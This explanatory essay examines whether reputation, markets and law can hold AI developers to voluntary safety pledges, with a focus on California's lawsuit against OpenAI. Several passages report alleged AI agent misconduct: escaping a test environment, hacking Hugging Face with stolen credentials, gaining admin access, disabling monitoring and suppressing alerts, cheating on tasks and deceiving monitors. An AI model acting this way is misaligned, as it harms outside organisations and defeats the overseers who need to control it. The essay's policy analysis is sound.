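Many customers could switch to another AI model fairly easily, but they often have little reason to. A business that pays for a coding assistant gets the same assistant whether or not the developer tested it properly for biological risks, and other people would bear most of the harm from a skipped test. Customers have more reason to care whether a model stays within its instructions. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since a model that goes beyond its instructions is a poor product as well as a safety risk.

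Investors may reward a company for making a pledge without checking whether it keeps it. King and Lenox note that some managers of socially responsible funds favoured firms that adopted their trade association's standards. A serious safety failure also did not visibly deter investors in OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation about two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

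Insurers could charge more to developers that skip audits or tests, but the increase might be too small to matter. If skipping a test raises the chance of a $1 billion claim from 1% to 2%, the insurer's expected cost rises by $10 million. Adding that to the premium would have little effect on a company that earns hundreds of millions by releasing a model early. An insurer would have more influence if it refused cover and the developer could not operate without it. There is little public evidence that insurers have put either kind of pressure on frontier developers over their pledges.

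Governments are large customers and could refuse to buy from a company that breaks its word. The White House could have made federal contracts conditional on keeping the Accord, but there is no penalty for breaking it. A government may also hesitate to drop one of the few companies that can supply the most capable models.

In July 2024, Democratic senators wrote to Altman to ask what OpenAI was doing to meet its public safety commitments, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Such a letter does a company little harm unless the senators follow it with hearings or legislation.

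### Has a broken pledge cost any developer money?

There appears to be no published study showing that an AI developer lost sales, investment or recruits because it broke or withdrew a safety pledge. This seems true even of Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, which is probably the clearest case to study.

Even if breaking a promise did a company a lot of reputational damage, the effect would be hard to measure. Suppose a company's revenue would have doubled in a year, but it loses 5% of its customers because it broke a promise. Its revenue still grows by about 90%, and outsiders cannot see the growth it missed. If the company is listed, economists can compare the change in its share price just after the news with the movement of the market. But Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in September 2026, and a broken AI pledge may affect too little of Google's or Meta's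 business to show up in their share prices.

Events also overlap. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that in the week OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, it also signed the White House Accord and launched a new model at a fifth of Astra's price, and the press reported a Federal Trade Commission investigation into its safety practices. If OpenAI's sales had changed that month, nobody could have said with confidence which of these events was the cause.

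Changes of policy are easier to observe. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and had threatened to take away their equity if they refused. The agreements also forbade them to mention that they had signed. OpenAI released former employees from these terms soon after the story appeared. Publicity worked quickly here, but Piper had a written contract to show, the terms were plainly OpenAI's own, and dropping them did not delay a product.

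### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry offers better evidence, because its companies had to report their emissions. In 1989 its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme to improve its members' safety and public image. Members had to adopt over 100 management practices, but the programme did not specify how much they should cut pollution. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

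King and Lenox used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. Around 130 of these firms were in the programme in 1990, and 160 were by 1996. King and Lenox gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of industry, and compared the prediction with what the facility had reported.

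Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members. Large companies and those with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, were also more likely to be members. After 1990, members did not improve faster than other companies. In the main comparison they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership did not help than that it did harm.

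Members also improved less than non-members relative to the years before the programme. From 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 10.8 percentage points a year faster than they had before. Members cut theirs only 10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7 points faster, which was almost the same rate as before. Emissions across the industry still fell by nearly half over the period studied, so a member could have cited its own falling emissions as proof that the programme worked. Only a comparison with non-members would have shown otherwise.

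King and Lenox suggest that the programme acted as a "smoke screen". Once good and bad companies had signed the same code, outsiders found it harder to tell them apart, and a poor performer could use its membership to deflect criticism. They acknowledge that their study explains only a small part of the variation between companies, and that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

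The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants regulate one another, contrasts with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program. A study by Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, government regulation reduced competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish those that ignored the institute. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has only a few leading companies, but they compete fiercely and have no comparable regulator behind their pledges.

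Responsible Care later became stricter. The industry told The Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced its old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. If so, criticism changed the industry's behaviour, but it took more than a decade and depended on emissions data that the law had forced companies to publish. AI has no equivalent, and the scorecards of AI developers mostly record what companies choose to disclose.

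### When companies follow through

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities that had promised their regulator to find and correct their own violations. They found that these facilities went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But the improvement came from facilities with clean records, and they found no evidence of it at facilities that had often broken the rules before.

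Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, then examined what made companies keep such promises at facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because some only wanted to make the threat go away. Facilities with poor records were again less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

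Jessica Ruvinsky, summarising the research for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, writes that regulators' "watchful eyes" mattered more than "their shaking fists". Short told her that activists could provide "another set of eyeballs". This is encouraging for AI, where journalists and non-profits do much of the monitoring. But the facilities in these studies already had legal duties, and activists reading an AI company's website are a poor substitute for inspectors who could enter those facilities.

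The research also suggests caution about promises companies make just after a scandal, when they most want to reduce outside pressure. Toffel and Short found that regulators relaxed their scrutiny of facilities that had promised to police themselves. If politicians do the same for AI companies that sign a pledge, they may remove one of the companies' main reasons to keep it.

### Employees as critics and witnesses

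Employees can hurt a developer more directly than most customers can. They may know about a breach before outsiders do, and rivals want to hire them. Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI, left in May 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, joined Anthropic that August, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems.

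These departures and protests embarrassed the companies, but they do not show that any company struggled to recruit. People also leave for better pay or more interesting work. When the employees who care most about safety resign, the company loses the staff most likely to object to a broken promise.

Some who left OpenAI said they could not speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly advanced AI. Miles Brundage, who left in October 2024, wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). In June 2024, a group of current and former employees called on AI companies to stop using broad confidentiality agreements that prevent whistleblowers from speaking out. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously for fear of reprisals,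 according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups involved.

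The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, carried by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. METR had hired Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, to help with the Hugging Face investigation.

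OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. The company fired all three about a week later. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

The two sides disagree about why the researchers were dismissed. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it had found a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. It denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations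 went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

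Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Two of the three had worked closely with outside researchers, which fits the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to discourage such work. But the employees who talk to outsiders most also have the most chances to reveal something they should not. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for keeping the details private. He also points to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. That earlier dispute has made many people less willing to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt.

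### How fear and confidentiality hide breaches

The dismissals may make OpenAI's other employees more cautious, whatever the company's reasons were. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

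A small change in willingness to speak can matter a great deal. Suppose ten employees know about a breach, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

If fear cuts each employee's chance of reporting the breach to 5%, the chance that anyone reports it falls to about 40%. At 2%, it falls to 18%, and the penalty needed to deter the breach rises from about 1.5 times the company's gain to 5.5 times, even if every report leads to punishment. In practice, employees do not decide independently, since one well-publicised dismissal can frighten them all at once.

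Developers need some secrecy. The 2023 commitments require companies to protect unreleased model weights against insiders, so a company that let staff share anything with anyone would break them. Confidentiality rules become a problem when they are so broad or unclear that an employee cannot tell whether reporting a safety problem to an auditor is allowed. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but an employee may not know which ones. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule could name the auditors, the subjects employees may discuss and the channels they may use. The company would then find it harder to use a pretext to dismiss an employee who followed the rule, and easier to justify dismissing one who broke it.

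OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they agreed with the researchers' recommendations. Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. In his view, the company can convince its staff only by making some sacrifice, such as letting critics keep speaking and advance in their careers.

### Does competition defeat reputation?

A developer that keeps an expensive promise may lose more to its rivals than it gains in trust. Suppose a company and its rival have both promised to delay their models for extra testing. The table gives the company's profit, in billions of dollars, before any damage to its reputation:

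| | Rival keeps the promise | Rival breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the promise | 3 | 0 |
| Company breaks the promise | 4 | 2 |

The company earns more by breaking the promise, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both break it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it.

Now suppose that breaking the promise also lowers a company's payoff by 1.5 because it loses trust. If the rival keeps its word, the company earns 3 by doing the same and only 2.5 by breaking the promise. If the rival breaks its word, the company earns 0 by keeping the promise and 0.5 by breaking it. Each company now does best to copy the other. Fear for its reputation can thus be strong enough to make a company keep its promise when its rival does, but too weak to make it do so when the rival doesn't.

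The damage to its reputation would have to exceed 2 before the company kept its promise whatever other companies did. But the damage is probably smaller when they all break the promise, because customers and employees then have no better company to switch to.

Developers seem to see their own position similarly. Balesni proposed that companies jointly agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot see. In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI said that keeping models open to monitoring "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. None of them suggested that a good reputation would be enough reward for a company that held back alone.

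The events of September 2026 support the more hopeful view that one promise can prompt another. Altman matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators on the day Amodei made it. He had reasons to respond quickly. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had appeared in late August, and Jacob Coxon had since resigned from Anthropic with a widely reported warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. If Altman had refused, critics could have compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had just made a specific offer.

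Altman could easily match Anthropic's promise in words, but the access that OpenAI announced in November fell short of what he had promised. Korbak wrote on X that Altman's statement now looked like "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", Boise State Public Radio reported. OpenAI did admit outside assessors, so the promise was not empty and may have had some effect. But in the meantime OpenAI had also promised an external auditor under the White House Accord, and its own staff were putting pressure on it, so nobody can tell how much it would have done if Anthropic had promised nothing.

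## Can a company be taken to court for breaking a safety pledge?

Governments, investors and customers can sometimes sue a company over a voluntary safety pledge, but in most cases they must show that the company misled people, not just that it broke its promise. A developer that sincerely promises extra testing and later runs out of time has broken its word but has not necessarily deceived anyone. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may become the first major test of how the law on deception applies to a frontier developer's safety claims.

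### What an enforcer has to prove

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive business practices. In a policy statement of 1983, the FTC set out what makes a practice deceptive:

1. The company makes a claim, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers it misleads are acting reasonably.
3. The claim is material, which means that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

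The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. But nobody else can sue under Section 5, so a customer who feels misled has to either persuade the FTC to act or sue under another law.

An FTC case against Uber shows how the law can apply to a claim about internal monitoring. In 2014, after reports that Uber employees had looked up customers' journeys, the company said it had a strict policy on access to personal data and closely monitored how staff used the data. The FTC alleged in 2017 that Uber had stopped using its automated monitoring system less than a year after building it. Uber settled without paying a fine but agreed to outside privacy audits every two years for 20 years.

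The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek fines from one that breaks a settlement order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. A first FTC case over an AI pledge might therefore cost the developer little, but the resulting order could make the pledge binding for many years.

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers fraudulent, unlawful and unfair business practices. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even unintentionally. It is unlawful if it breaks another law. Courts have defined unfair practices in several ways, one of which is to weigh a practice's harm against its benefits.

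California's attorney general and some local prosecutors can seek injunctions and civil penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and they can obtain an injunction or get their money back, but not damages. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission, which makes it easier for advocacy groups to sue.

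Materiality could be a problem in any case about AI safety, because the people at risk are often not customers. If a developer exaggerates how well it contains its experimental agents, the likely victims are companies such as Hugging Face, and a judge may doubt that the claim influenced anyone's decision to subscribe to ChatGPT. An enforcer could reply that customers trust the developer with their data. Florida, which is also suing OpenAI, alleges that OpenAI's agents posted ChatGPT users' images online, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). If that is true, the security of OpenAI's agents matters directly to its customers.

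### Which safety statements could support a case?

Courts do not treat puffery as deception, because they assume that no reasonable person relies on vague boasting. They mainly ask whether a claim is specific enough for someone to prove it true or false. Here are four statements about AI safety, starting with the one that a court would be most likely to treat as actionable, meaning capable of supporting a legal claim:

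1. "The UK AI Security Institute tested this model for 30 days before release." This is an invented example, but companies make similar claims. It describes a past event and gives a number, so a court could compare it with the institute's records. If the institute had the model for only a week, the company would have little to argue about except whether the difference mattered to anyone.

2. OpenAI's alleged assurance that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. "Strict" is a matter of opinion, but "constant" is not, since records can show whether anyone was monitoring the agents. A court would probably treat the claim as factual if OpenAI's own words were close to California's description of them.

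3. OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to research on controlling future AI. A Hawaii resident who sued OpenAI cites it as an abandoned commitment in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The figure is specific, but the promise is about the future. Under ordinary fraud law, a promise is a false statement only if its maker did not intend to keep it at the time, and that is hard to prove. It is also doubtful that many customers chose ChatGPT because of it.

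4. "Safety is our highest priority." Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, made this statement in September 2025, as quoted in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). A court would probably call it puffery, because nobody can measure a company's priorities precisely enough to prove it false.

This ranking is only a guide, because courts also consider context. A vague claim can become misleading when it appears next to a specific one, or when a company uses it to reassure people about a problem it knows is getting worse.

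An enforcer has little basis for a case when a company openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The case would be much stronger if a company dropped a promise internally but continued to advertise it.

### What California accuses OpenAI of

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit makes one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The filing is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

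The deception claim concerns what OpenAI told the public about its testing. The introduction to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured people its experimental sessions took place "under strict control and with constant oversight", though it does not quote OpenAI's own words. The state also calls OpenAI's broader promises about safety and security deceptive. It alleges that OpenAI "in truth" developed models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks, try to deceive their monitors and attack other organisations' computers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

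OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. It also alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while training and experimenting with them, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

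This account is relevant to the deception claim as well as to OpenAI's competence, because a company that watched its agents constantly should not have needed the victim to tell it about an attack involving hundreds of them. OpenAI could reply that it had monitoring systems but they failed, so its assurance was mistaken but not dishonest. That defence would be weaker under the UCL than in an ordinary fraud case, because California does not have to prove intent.

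### The 80 incidents

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents".

The 80 cases may not all have been cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 attacks. A loss of control might be a serious break-in or an agent that briefly reached a website it was not supposed to use. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

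Among other incidents, the state alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* mentions foreign government databases that contain sensitive health information. Agents also allegedly broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

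California knows little about most of the 80 incidents and blames OpenAI. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of that month. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be true, since a company can brief investigators many times without handing over the documents they want.

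### The public-nuisance claim

The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised. Under California law, a public nuisance harms or interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. Courts have applied the law to products as well as to polluted water and blocked roads. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld most of a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous.

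California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value. It warns of possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. OpenAI's testing has not caused such an attack, so the state has to persuade the court that the risk itself, together with the break-ins so far, is serious enough. This claim is less legally familiar than the deception claim, but a company could face it even if it had made no promises.

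California has a frontier AI statute, SB 53, which bars large developers from making misleading statements about their compliance, as Fortune (2026) reports. But the cover of the complaint cites only the UCL and a nuisance statute, and IBTimes UK describes no separate claim under SB 53. The statute may still play a part, because the state could use a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice under the UCL. SB 53's duty to report safety incidents would have been of little use here because, according to KQED, it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

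### What California wants from the court

The state asks for an injunction, the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which would make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once and penalised both named defendants for all of them, the total would be

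80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That is trivial for a company seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But in a deception case, a court can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million people and counted each one as a violation, penalties of $2,500 per violation would total $2.5 billion. Judges can set lower amounts, so a total that high is unlikely.

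An injunction might matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards. OpenAI would then be legally required to do some of what it had only promised, and a court could punish it for failing.

Ho also expects that discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. This would help with verification as well as enforcement, because OpenAI could not choose which records the state sees, as it can with a voluntary auditor. But judges often let companies keep trade secrets out of the public record, and Myrow points out that a settlement before trial could leave the public with much less information.

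### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently since July to deal with misbehaving models, and that it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

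If OpenAI told the public that its tests were under constant oversight when they were not, that statement was misleading. OpenAI is right that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems, but this does not rebut the deception claim. OpenAI's improvements since July may help it more, because a judge who thinks the danger has passed has less reason to grant an injunction. Bonta also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, so OpenAI may not remain the only target.

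No court has found any of the state's allegations to be true. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published a week after the filing, reports only that Bonta had defended the suit in his newsletter, and mentions no ruling and no court response from OpenAI.

### The FTC inquiry and the other lawsuits

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating the AI industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, while Myrow describes it as following the attack. In mid-November, Myrow mentioned no charges or settlement and noted that such investigations can take years. If the FTC finds deception, it will probably seek a settlement like Uber's.

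Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and has since asked a court to forbid the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. It also wants to stop OpenAI from falsely advertising ChatGPT as "safe, accurate, or reliable". Reliability is easier to test than a company's commitment to safety, but OpenAI may argue that nobody takes such words to mean that a chatbot never makes mistakes.

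Advocacy groups are using California's UCL too. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke both the UCL and the state's computer-crime law. On 12 November four other organisations filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their examples include an AI agent's alleged false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups ask only for an injunction, and they must first show that they themselves lost money or property.

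Companies may also argue that courts should stay out of AI policy. In its first response to the Hawaii suit, OpenAI said that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. That suit asked a judge to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii until OpenAI demonstrated adequate safety measures. The argument is weaker in an ordinary deception case, because judges have long decided whether companies told the truth about complicated products and can do so without deciding how safe AI should be.

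### Promises to investors, customers and regulators

Deception law protects people in general, or at least consumers. Other laws apply when a company makes a safety claim or promise to someone in particular:

| Route | Who may sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud | Investors; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A material false or misleading statement, usually made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show that they relied on it and lost money |
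| False statements in the official documents for a share offering | Buyers of those shares | A material false statement or omission; they need not prove that the company intended it |
| Contract | Usually only the parties to the contract | A binding agreement and a breach; to get damages, also a loss |
| False claims for payment by a government contractor | The federal government, or a whistleblower on its behalf | A claim that the contractor knew, or should have suspected, was false, and that mattered to the payment |
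| Undertakings to a regulator | The regulator that obtained them | A breach of the agreed terms |

Shareholders can bring a securities case over a company's safety claims. Massey Energy, an American coal company, told investors that its mines had a low accident rate. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, shareholders sued, alleging that the company had misled them about safety. A federal judge let the case proceed, and the company that had since bought Massey agreed to pay $265 million to settle it.

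Frontier developers are becoming more exposed to lawsuits from investors. Lyn (2026) reports in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* that SpaceX, which owns xAI's chatbot Grok, began selling shares to the public in June 2026, and that OpenAI confidentially filed for its own offering that month. Anthropic has also been preparing one. A developer that describes its safety practices in offering documents has a strong reason to check every sentence, because buyers can sue over a false statement without showing that anybody lied. They would still have to show that the statement was material, which is easier if a safety failure could delay a major product.

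A public pledge is rarely a contract, because the public gives the company nothing in return. A business customer could negotiate a contract term, such as a requirement for an outside audit before each new model goes into the customer's product. If the company skipped the audit, the customer could sue, but the customer's loss might be small unless the model caused damage. Ordinary users have less bargaining power and usually have to accept terms that limit the company's liability.

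A federal agency could write a safety pledge into a purchasing contract. If the developer knowingly billed the government while falsely certifying that it had complied, it could owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. A whistleblower can start such a case and receive part of the money, so an employee who knows about a breach would have a financial reason to report it.

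A court can reject a claim for being filed too late without deciding whether the company kept its promise. Elon Musk accused OpenAI of taking his money and then abandoning its nonprofit mission. In 2026 a jury rejected his suit because he had waited too long to file it, ArcaMax reports.

OpenAI's undertakings to California and Delaware are probably its strongest safety promises. When the company wanted to change its corporate structure in 2025, the two states' attorneys general could have complicated or halted the plan because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let the restructuring go ahead after signing a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the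 Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The terms Delaware announced allow the committee to halt a release.

An attorney general who sued over these undertakings would only have to prove that OpenAI had broken the terms, not that anybody relied on them or that a reasonable consumer would have cared. But the public cannot enforce them, and an attorney general may decide not to. Neither of the two claims in California's suit is for breach of the agreement.

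### Would lawsuits teach companies to promise less?

Legal liability gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 95% chance of keeping a specific testing pledge, and breaking the pledge would cost it $1 billion. The pledge has an expected cost of 0.05 × $1 billion, or $50 million. If the specific wording earns the company only $20 million in goodwill, it is better off promising that it "aims to test thoroughly", even if it intended to keep the stronger pledge.

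Some developers already word their pledges cautiously, as Anthropic does in its roadmap. But this is weak evidence that lawsuits cause the cautious wording, since the Seoul pledges left companies plenty of discretion in 2024 and Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

The risk to disclosure may be more serious. California bases part of its case on OpenAI's own reports about its failures, and the number 80 comes from what the company told the attorney general. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta noted OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports his argument that the attack was foreseeable. A company that had investigated less and warned nobody would have given him less evidence, so other developers might decide not to look too closely for incidents.

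Liability can discourage useful promises, since the developer in the example was sincere. One reply is that promises without liability are worth less, as Schelling's point about the right to be sued implies. The public loses very little if lawsuits discourage only pledges that companies never expected to keep.

Experience with privacy promises is more encouraging. The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers at large American companies around 2010, and many said the threat of FTC enforcement was an important influence on their work. Interviews cannot show how many promises the companies avoided making, but these suggest that this kind of law can improve companies' conduct as well as change what they promise.

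Liability for every missed research goal could discourage many honest statements, because a developer has limited control over whether researchers will solve a difficult safety problem by a certain date. Courts and enforcers could reduce this harm by treating false descriptions of current practice differently from honest failures. A developer can find out whether it monitors its agents around the clock before it says so in public, so liability for false descriptions should discourage few honest statements.

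Enforcers can also be more lenient with companies that report their own failures. The US Environmental Protection Agency does this for companies that promptly disclose and correct violations. A similar policy for AI could reduce the penalty without excusing the conduct, which would give developers less reason to avoid looking for incidents. Some would still prefer to make no public promises, but SB 53 requires the largest developers in California to publish a safety framework and follow it.

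## Which laws turn safety pledges into legal duties?

An enforcer who sues over deception has to show that a company misled people. A legislature can simplify the case by turning the promised conduct into a legal duty, so that the enforcer only has to show that the company failed to do it. Lawmakers have used three designs:

- **Follow your own policy.** A developer must write a safety policy, publish it and obey it, but decides most of the content. California's SB 53 mainly works this way, and New York and Illinois have copied much of it.
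- **Meet a duty that the law defines.** The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce their risks, whatever their own policies contain.
- **Sign a code.** A developer can show that it complies with the law by following an officially approved code of practice. The EU uses such a code alongside its AI Act.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

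*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. Developers had already made voluntary promises on most of these. But the act sets no threshold and requires no particular test. For example, a developer must describe how it "approaches" using third parties for assessment, but the act does not specify how often it must use them.

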